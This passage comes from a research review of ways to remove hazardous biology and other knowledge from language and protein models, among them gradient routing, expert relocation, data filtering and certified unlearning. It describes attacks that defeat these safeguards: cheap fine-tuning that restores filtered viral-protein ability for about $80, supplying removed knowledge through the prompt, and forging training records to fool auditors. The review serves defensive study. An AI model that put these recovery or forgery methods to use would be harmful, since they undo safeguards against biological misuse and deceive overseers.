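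To test whether the deleted subjects would come back, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 512 sequences about each subject, or about 0.5 million tokens. They allowed up to 200 passes through this text and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning again mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. The researchers say this test represents a limited adversary, and that someone with much more data or computing power should expect to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

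The retraining text amounts to about 1.3% of the virology text in the original training data. Shilov and colleagues' test is more informative about how hard recovery is, because they retrained until the subject had fully returned and reported how much text this took. A test with a fixed amount of text shows only that recovery takes more than that amount.

### Larger models and a fixed attack

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They kept virology and deleted the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on deleted subjects fell, and so did the ratio after retraining. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size.

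This trend is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues note in their summary of the work that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the deleted subjects. The ratio doesn't show this because it compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and ordinary models also improve with size.

The attack's fixed size also partly explains the growing resistance to retraining. The attack stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew about a hundredfold, so it equaled about 20% of the text on each restricted subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker facing a larger model could use more text. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

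Even the largest model was small by current standards. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning before release would strengthen or weaken the separation.

Deleting a module doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this too. When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still help once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone argued in reply that a company could monitor what users feed into a closed model, and that making the model read millions of tokens of virology would at least cost more. Developers can't monitor open-weight models this way, because people can run them on their own.

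### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering came when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled text as ordinary text. GRAM trained on it with every module switched on and learning, so that the right module could absorb it.

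After deletion, scores on the restricted subjects were 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other methods. GRAM did slightly worse than filtering on ordinary text, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.99. The filtered model had read half of the dangerous text, so it was no longer really a model that had never been taught it.

The missing labels were chosen at random, which probably favours GRAM. Each unlabelled virology paper resembled labelled papers already used to train the virology module. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a long discussion of something else that contains one dangerous detail, and a module may absorb those less well. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier, but Shilov and colleagues had no perfect labels for measuring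 what the classifier missed.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Routing during pretraining can't help a developer whose model is already trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to move a trained model's hazardous knowledge into removable weights. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small MLPs called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer uses only those with the highest scores. Each layer of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 of these experts and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on.

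REX has four main steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most compared with ordinary text. Copy them and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the copies, and ordinary text changes only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra terms in the training loss teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies. Attention and other shared weights stay frozen.
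3. Delete the copies.
4. Apply RMU to some of the remaining weights to suppress what is left.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
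| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU and fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the copies lowered accuracy much less than the final scores suggest. After the deletion, Qwen3.5 kept about 65% of the original model's accuracy above chance. RMU caused most of the remaining drop, and fine-tuning then brought the score back to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before RMU. The same happened in Intern-S2. The fine-tuning could hardly have taught the models that much biology, so RMU had only suppressed the knowledge that the deletion left behind.

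The deletion still had some effect. After the same fine-tuning, models that had gone through relocation scored about 16 points lower than models treated with RMU alone. In Intern-S2, accuracy was 64.3% after the researchers deleted the copies and about 79% after they deleted an equal number of randomly chosen original experts, so the copies did carry some of the biology.

Jin and colleagues emphasise a better result, in which Qwen3.5 ended at 42.8%. To get it, they put the copies back after RMU, fine-tuned the whole model, and deleted the copies again before release. They reason that the router sends biology-related text to the copies, so deleting the copies also removes most of what the model learns about biology during fine-tuning. This could help a developer keep the knowledge from returning during its own fine-tuning. But someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the copies,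 so the 63.0% result is a better guide to what their fine-tuning might recover.

The researchers also found that putting the copies back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and concluded that the copies store the hazardous knowledge. This shows that the copies are enough to restore the answers, but not that the rest of the model had lost the knowledge. Before RMU, the same model scored 62.9% without any copies. Some of the increase may come from the copies letting text bypass the experts that RMU had altered, which would let the model use knowledge that was only suppressed.

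Relocation therefore warrants less confidence than routing from the start. In selective gradient masking, the remaining weights were never trained directly on labelled hazardous text. In REX, they were trained on it throughout pretraining, and the method depends on the original experts losing that knowledge later. Relocation can't remove it from the attention weights, which are frozen during that step. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays behind, which is why they add RMU. REX did well against nine unlearning methods, but a comparison with a never-taught model would better show what remains.

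The stronger case for routing from the start also depends on records that a released model doesn't contain. An outside auditor can't tell from a file with one attention head and 64 neurons zeroed in every layer which text trained the other weights. The auditor would need the data labels and a trustworthy record of the training run, or would have to retrain the model and compare it with one trained without text on the subject.

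## Models never trained on the dangerous data

By most tests so far, removal succeeds if the altered model behaves like one that never saw the dangerous data. How much safety this provides depends on how safe that unexposed model is, which researchers can test by filtering the dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering gives stronger evidence than editing that the model does not store the knowledge, but the knowledge may still be easy to restore.

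### Filtering biology out of web text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text about dangerous biology. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and a program searched the training text for them. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to raise concern, and the filter kept them.
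2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous subjects. A leaflet on covering coughs might mention pathogens often enough for the program to flag it, but the classifier should let it through.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of those in the main training set. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

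They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, the usual test. A model could therefore score well above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second test of 1,076 questions, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

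On the first test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. On the second, the filtered models scored at about chance. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

Filtering seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for changing general behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can produce rude or compliant answers without having learned any particular fact, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents that a filter can find.

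### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack far better than the models with circuit breaking. The researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences applied after training.

A milder test is more informative about what the weights hold. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not rise. Similar training had undone RMU in Doshi and Stickland's experiments, so the result suggests that the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

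One attack, which directly altered the filtered models' internal activations, did raise their scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that it taught the models to guess well rather than giving them access to biological knowledge.

They were similarly surprised when they tried to strengthen the filter by adding false documents about dangerous biology to the training data. The documents gave no clear extra protection, and fine-tuning on them often *raised* the filtered models' scores. Since the documents were meant to be wrong, the models had probably become more familiar with biology questions without learning the facts. A rising score during retraining is therefore imperfect evidence even that a model is learning the subject.

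O'Brien and colleagues concede that resistance to 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 used in the original training. An attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, at little extra cost.

### Dangerous knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "ununlearning" for putting removed or never-learned knowledge into a model through its prompt. In the paper's example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", partly because it needs some of them to reason about zebras. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the simpler concepts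 too, which would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

In symbols, if *M* is the original model, *M*′ the model without the knowledge and *x* a question about it, the attacker looks for a context such that

*M*′(context + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*).

The argument applies to every removal method, because none can remove more of the knowledge than never training on it would. If a user can supply the knowledge to a model that was never trained on it, the same approach should work on a model that had it removed. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, a safeguard they can't enforce once the weights are public.

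*UnUnlearning* argues from examples, while *Deep Ignorance* reports an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this, because it disrupts how a model processes such text, whatever its source. The two defences also complemented each other in several other tests. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

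The experiment shows only that a filtered model can find an answer in a paragraph, not that it could combine many papers into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That is reassuring for simple lookups, but less so for a model that can search the web and reason about what it finds, because much of its usefulness comes from choosing and connecting sources. A developer who claims that a filtered model fails tests of dangerous biology therefore needs to say whether the model had access to documents during the tests.

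### Filtering single tokens

A document filter can only keep or discard whole pages. A page about farming may contain two sentences on treating an infection, and a model can learn from fragments like these. GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases in English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens and keeps the rest of the page.

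The researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Tokens that strongly activated several medical features counted as medical, along with some of their neighbours. Running the autoencoder on all the training data would have cost too much, so they trained a smaller classifier to reproduce its labels.

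They then tried two ways of filtering. In *loss masking*, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical token in the input.

After token filtering, a model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in subjects further from medicine.

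In this series, training text grows in proportion to model size, so training compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold reduction in compute corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller (√7,000 ≈ 84), or about 22 million weights. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million, so the exact figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve below the sizes the researchers trained. They also measured the error mainly on medical tokens, which gives a larger effect than averaging over every word in a medical paper would.

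The slowdown increased steadily as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses or from a few examples in its prompt.

The 7,000-fold figure is a poor measure of how hard the knowledge is to restore. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. Token removal therefore took about nine times as much text to reverse as document filtering, although its slowdown was more than 200 times as large. The larger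 models were also easier to restore than the smaller ones, relative to the computing used in pretraining.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeats this kind of test and gives absolute amounts. A document-filtered model with one billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's error on medical papers, while a token-filtered model needed 230,000. The document-filtered model probably recovered so quickly partly by adapting to the style of the papers, so matching the error doesn't show that it had learned medicine.

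Glarou and Jaggi then added suppression to the filter. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they ran one step that trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Restoring the capability then took 2.09 million tokens of retraining, about 20 times as much as with filtering alone but still only 0.01% of the pretraining text. The suppressed model was harder to restore than one never taught the subject, even though it had been exposed to medical text throughout training, so needing a lot of retraining does not prove that a model never encountered the subject.

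### Protein models without viral proteins

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for open models that work on biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. They then tested whether it could predict which mutations help SARS-CoV-2 escape the immune system. Neither the original training data nor the fine-tuning data included that virus.

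Before fine-tuning, Evo 2 did no better than guessing. Afterwards it scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. The recovery was modest, and without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could say how much of the lost ability had returned.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained the missing comparison models for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). The team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models use the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that researchers write as a string of letters. ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string, much as a language model predicts words.

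The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 49.5 million protein sequences. They also trained them on filtered versions of the data, in which each filter removed everything the narrower ones did and more:

| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
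| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At the largest size, they trained only the unfiltered, tier 1 and tier 0 versions. They used two even narrower groups, viruses on biosecurity control lists and influenza A, only for testing.

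Filtering made every model worse at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. It hardly affected predictions for other proteins. The largest filtered models were also worse at two tasks with more practical use: predicting which parts of a folded protein touch each other, and ranking mutations by their effect. The researchers scored each model's ranking by how well it agreed with laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

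Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's average score for ranking viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the tier 1 model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the two gained almost equally. Filtering thus prevented most of the improvement from increasing model size on viral proteins, with very little loss on other proteins.

The averages hide large differences between virus families. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the largest tier 1 model's mutation score fell by 0.342. The score fell by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so on this test filtering would have done almost nothing for a developer worried mainly about influenza. One likely reason for the difference is that the unfiltered models did best on retroviruses, so their scores there had further to fall.

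### Restoration for under 80 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that the tier 1 filter had removed. They counted a model as recovered when its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered on both letter prediction and mutation ranking.

The most expensive case was letter prediction in the largest model, which took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. To convert the upper figure into money, they started from the peak speed of an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, which is 989 trillion operations per second. They assumed that the fine-tuning used 34% of that speed and that an hour on the chip costs $4:

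- Operations per hour: 989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸, or 1.21 exaFLOPs
- Time needed: 24 / 1.21 ≈ 20 hours
- Cost: 20 × $4 ≈ $80, or $79 before rounding the hours

The same conversion gives these costs for the three largest sizes:

| Model size | Letter prediction | Cost | Mutation ranking | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs | Under $0.50 |
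| 650 million weights | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs | $2–4 |
| 3 billion weights | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs | $16–23 |

The fine-tuning used at most 1.31 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pretraining. By the same conversion, pretraining the largest model would have cost about $19,000, so the attacker would pay less than half a percent of the developer's cost.

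Fine-tuning made the restored models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap it had closed on viral ones. After further training on laboratory measurements, the largest restored and unfiltered models scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins. Fine-tuning had apparently restored an ability that later training could build on.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of reversing *Deep Ignorance*. Its four attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that a single attack that retrains all the weights would take close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They concluded that reversal would cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset.

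The estimate assumes that 10,000 steps would restore what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues say only that their models resisted attacks of up to that length, so a full restoration may take longer. But even at several times the price, almost anyone with the skill to use the computing could afford it.

### Teaching a model something it never knew

Restoring a capability with relatively little training means something different here than it did for unlearned models. When Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU model's score with ten harmless examples, they uncovered knowledge that the model still stored. The protein models needed hundreds of millions of tokens from the removed viral families, which is enough to teach them about those families, and they had no other source for most of what they learned.

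Another result supports this reading. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data of a 650-million-weight model, its performance dropped mainly on those families. The model had evidently learned about each family mostly from that family's own sequences, and could not easily infer the missing information from the others.

The filtered models still had some ability to work with viral proteins, though. Proteins from different organisms follow many of the same physical rules, so a model can apply what it learned from one group to another. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins raised its average score on a set of viral mutation tests from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without fine-tuning. The same measurements improved the unfiltered model even more, so the filter still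 made a difference, but an attacker could recover some of the ability with data that the filter had allowed.

The company Scale, describing a study it carried out with several universities and safety organisations, says that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological models trained on filtered data, where common techniques can recover it. If so, filtering sequences out of the training data does not guarantee that the weights contain nothing useful about them. Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, anything the model could infer about a virus from related organisms would count as information it still holds.

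Even with these qualifications, the protein models show that knowledge can be largely absent from the weights and still be cheap to restore. Suppose a developer unlearned viral proteins so thoroughly that the resulting model was indistinguishable from the tier 0 model. That would be about the strongest evidence possible that the weights no longer stored the removed knowledge, but anyone with the public sequences could still restore the lost performance for about $80.

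Maiwald and colleagues do not claim that this would enable someone to cause harm. They measured how well models predict properties of viral proteins, and no benchmark yet connects those scores to biological risk. They also trained only one model of each kind, all with the same design, which is relatively weak on viruses. However, they tried only straightforward fine-tuning, so attacks that need fewer resources may exist.

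### What could make restoration expensive

Defenders of filtering can reply that restoring a missing ability takes more computing in larger models. In the protein study, the computing needed grew faster than model size. The largest model had 20 times as many weights as the 150-million-weight one, and restoring its letter prediction took at least 32 times as much computing. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the computing needed could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

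Part of this growth occurs because larger models use more computing per token. The 3-billion-weight model used 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million-weight model. Dividing the larger model's range of 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which includes the smaller model's range of 4.1 to 4.6. The larger model may therefore have needed no more viral data than the smaller one.

If a model with 300 billion weights needed no more data than the largest one here, only more computing per token, restoring it would cost roughly 100 times as much, or about $8,000. If the cost instead grew with the 1.5th power of size, it would be about $80,000. Both figures extrapolate far beyond any model tested, but size alone would probably stop hobbyists before it stopped a well-funded group. The developer's own costs would also rise with size, and computing tends to get cheaper over time.

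Finding data to train on may be a more serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to become the main bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that a good set of training documents might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. The comparison is loose, since much of the WMDP budget presumably paid experts to write and check test questions that an attacker doesn't need. But WMDP also avoids truly dangerous information, and an attacker who wanted that would have to recognise it and judge whether it was correct. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the success of an attack.

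The dollar figures also don't account for the skill required, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models. It describes data filtering as a way to slow or deter adversaries rather than block them.

If data is the bottleneck, governments and scientific databases could restrict access to it. Maiwald and colleagues find their results encouraging for this approach. Their models needed sequences from a viral family to become good at predicting it, so withholding those sequences from attackers should limit what they can restore. But most of the relevant data for today's protein models is already public, so restrictions would mainly help with sequences not yet published.

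## Mathematical proofs of removal

Experiments test only the attacks that researchers try, so a proof that a capability is gone would be stronger evidence. For some methods, there are proofs that the influence of particular training examples has been removed, but a model can lose that influence completely and still have the capability.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, wanted to delete single examples, such as a photograph whose owner has withdrawn permission, without training a new model each time. They compare two procedures. One trains on the full dataset and then removes the example. The other trains on the dataset without it. Both involve chance, so each can produce many different models. Removal is ε-certified if, for every set *T* of possible models,

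*e*^(−ε) ≤ P(edited model is in *T*) / P(retrained model is in *T*) ≤ *e*^ε.

If ε is 0, the two procedures produce every model equally often, and nobody can tell from the weights which one the developer used. At ε = 1, a value Guo and colleagues used in several experiments, one procedure can be up to about 2.7 times as likely as the other to produce a given model. An observer who starts with even odds could then become at most 73% sure that the model had once trained on the example. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%. A looser version lets the bound fail with a small probability δ.

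Getting close to the retrained weights does not prove removal. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a particular example was in the training data. Shrinking this weight to 0.001 barely changes the model's answers, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the example was in the training data.

Their own method takes one step,

**w**⁻ = **w** + *H*⁻¹Δ,

where **w** is the trained weights, Δ is the slope that the removed example contributed to the training loss, and *H* is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. Suppose a model has a single weight, and training sets it to minimise the total squared distance from the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The result is their average, 5. To remove the 9, take the slope of its squared distance at 5, which is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and divide by the curvature from the other two numbers, 2 + 2 = 4. The step is −2, and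 the new weight is 3, the average of 2 and 4.

The step is exact here because the loss is a squared distance. With other losses it leaves a small error, which might reveal something about the removed example. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random term to the loss before training, so a developer can't apply this certificate to a model already trained without that term. The errors also add up over successive removals, and once they exceed what the random term can hide, the developer has to retrain from scratch.

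In one experiment, a linear classifier sorted photographs of scenes using features from a network trained on public images. Preparing the classifier for more than 10,000 removals lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. The certificate covered only the linear classifier, because the public images used to train the network didn't need to be removed. In a language model, the dangerous knowledge would be in the underlying network.

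### Retraining on part of the data

Retraining avoids approximation, and *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to do it with less computation. In this method, called SISA, the developer divides the training data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Each shard is further divided into slices, which are added to the training one at a time, and the developer saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the copy saved just before its slice was added and retrains that one model from there without the example. The result has exactly the same probability distribution as if the example had never been in the training data, so ε is 0.

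With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method handled 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, whose photographs are much harder to classify, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from a trained network reduced that drop to about two points.

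SISA saves little retraining when the material to remove is spread widely. If 100 documents about a dangerous subject are scattered at random over 20 shards, each shard has only a 0.6% chance of containing none of them, so the developer would probably have to retrain every model. A developer who could identify the documents beforehand could put them all in one shard, which would resemble the removable modules described earlier.

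The guarantee also depends on how the developer chooses what to delete. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee holds for deletion requests that don't depend on the models already produced. A developer who tests a model for dangerous knowledge and then decides which documents to delete is making requests that do depend on those models, known as adaptive requests. The paper shows how to extend deletion guarantees to adaptive requests by choosing the shards independently of one another.

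### An audit of certificates for deep networks

Guo and colleagues' proof requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys where training could settle. Deep networks have non-convex losses, and Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, count only a handful of recent methods with proofs that apply to such losses.

Researchers tested several unlearning methods on a small image classifier. In each run, they trained the model on the data to be kept and a random half of the candidate batches of pictures, then unlearned that half. They tried to guess from the final model which candidate batches it had been trained on. Guessing better than chance puts a lower limit on ε.

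One method adjusts the weights much as Guo and colleagues' does, and its proof assumes convexity. In the audit, its ε was at least 142.5, so the definition would have to allow a ratio above 10⁶¹, which is too loose to guarantee anything. Two methods whose proofs cover networks with non-convex losses passed the audit.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. For one of the two methods, the audit put the lower limit on ε at about zero, even with settings that guaranteed only an ε of 100,000. Sarmasarkar and colleagues suggest that either the method removes far more than guaranteed or the audit is too weak to detect what remains.

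### Removing examples without removing the subject

Even a perfect certificate may provide little evidence that a capability is gone. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that researchers often call by the same name. *Untraining* removes the influence of the listed examples, so the right comparison is a model retrained without them. *Unlearning*, in the paper's sense, removes everything the model learned from the whole category of data that the examples represent, so the right comparison is a model retrained without any of that category, including examples nobody listed.

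Suppose 10,000 pages of a model's training data explain Morse code, and a developer perfectly removes the influence of 100 of them. A model retrained without those 100 pages would still learn Morse code from the other 9,900, so the edited model should be able to decode it too. The certificate would still be correct, because it covers only the influence of the 100 removed pages.

Triantafillou and colleagues note that leaving a model unchanged already counts as good untraining if the model hasn't memorised the listed examples and retraining without them would give much the same model. A test of whether the model had trained on those examples could also come back negative even if the model kept all its knowledge of the subject.

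The two goals are the same if the developer lists every relevant example, but developers can rarely do this for dangerous knowledge. They often work with someone else's pretrained model and don't know what it was trained on. The forget set may not be part of the training data.

Even with a complete list, a model may infer some of the missing knowledge from other material, as the filtered protein models did. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, from their definition because many kinds of examples may contribute to them. If hacking ability draws on ordinary programming knowledge, as Barez and colleagues argue, it isn't obvious which documents to leave out, and therefore which retrained model a certificate should refer to.

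The terminology can mislead readers of a safety report. A model could have "certifiably unlearned" some biology papers in Yoon and colleagues' narrower sense, which matches untraining, but not in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense.

### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an auditor cannot check removal by examining the final weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights. For example, if a model's only weight is the average of its training numbers, 2 and 4 give a weight of 3, but so do 1 and 5. An auditor who sees only the 3 cannot tell whether the training data included a 4.

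Neural networks also learn from averages, since each training step usually follows the average gradient of a batch of examples. A different batch may therefore produce almost the same step. Thudi and colleagues use this to *forge* a training record. For each step that used the example to be removed, they look for a batch without it that leads to nearly the same weights, and write that batch into the record instead. The record then describes a training run that never used the example, although the model hasn't changed.

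They tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew many random batches and kept the one that best reproduced a given training step. With batches of 1,000 pictures, the weights differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 pictures, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴. Replacing one picture of a digit is probably much easier than replacing every document on a subject, and a stricter check might catch these forgeries. But the experiment shows that a plausible training record isn't proof of how a model was made.

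Thudi and colleagues conclude that removal is a property of the procedure that produced the weights. Certified methods therefore need an audit to confirm that the developer ran the certified procedure, and Thudi and colleagues suggest cryptographic-style verification of the computation as one possible approach. Deeb and Roger's mutual-information definition also describes a procedure, not a single set of weights.

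A model's capabilities depend only on its weights, so two models with identical weights can do the same things even if only one was trained on the dangerous documents. An auditor who accepted a forged training record could approve a model that had lost none of the dangerous capability. Even an accurate record would not show what the model had worked out from the rest of its data.

### Traces around forgotten images

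Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, argue that an unlearned model can reveal traces of a forgotten image when someone alters the image slightly. They make many small random changes to the image and calculate

*r* = P(unlearned model labels the altered image correctly) / P(retrained model labels it correctly).

If the unlearned model classifies 60% of the altered copies correctly and the retrained model classifies 40% correctly, *r* is 1.5. A value above 1 indicates *residual knowledge*. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed it, although the changes to the images were too small to notice.

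They also prove that some disagreement between the two models is "inevitable" in high dimensions. They treat each image as a point on a sphere with *d* dimensions and allow changes of size τ. The probability that the models disagree about an image or a slightly altered copy is then at least

[2δ / (1 − *e*^(−ε))] × {1 − O[exp(−2ε − (*d* − 1)τ²/2)]}.

The part in curly brackets comes from the geometric fact that if a region covers half of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every point on the sphere is in the region or very close to it. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so with τ = 0.1 the factor exp(−(*d* − 1)τ²/2) is about 0.0000002, compared with 0.99 in three dimensions. So if the models disagree on half the sphere, almost every image has a point of disagreement nearby.

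"Inevitable" is a strong word for this result. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, as in some of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the part in square brackets is about 0.0003, so the theorem guarantees disagreement in only about one in 3,000 cases, and in none for exact retraining. The theorem also assumes that the models already disagree on at least half of the sphere, and most points on the sphere look nothing like real photographs.

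Disagreement between the unlearned model and a retrained one is also weak evidence of leftover knowledge, because two models retrained without the image from different random starting points would disagree on some altered copies too. It is better evidence if the unlearned model is consistently right more often. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and the proofs for some of the tested methods don't apply to deep networks. But the experiments do show that an auditor should test variations of the forgotten examples as well as the originals.

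### Proving that a model can't do something

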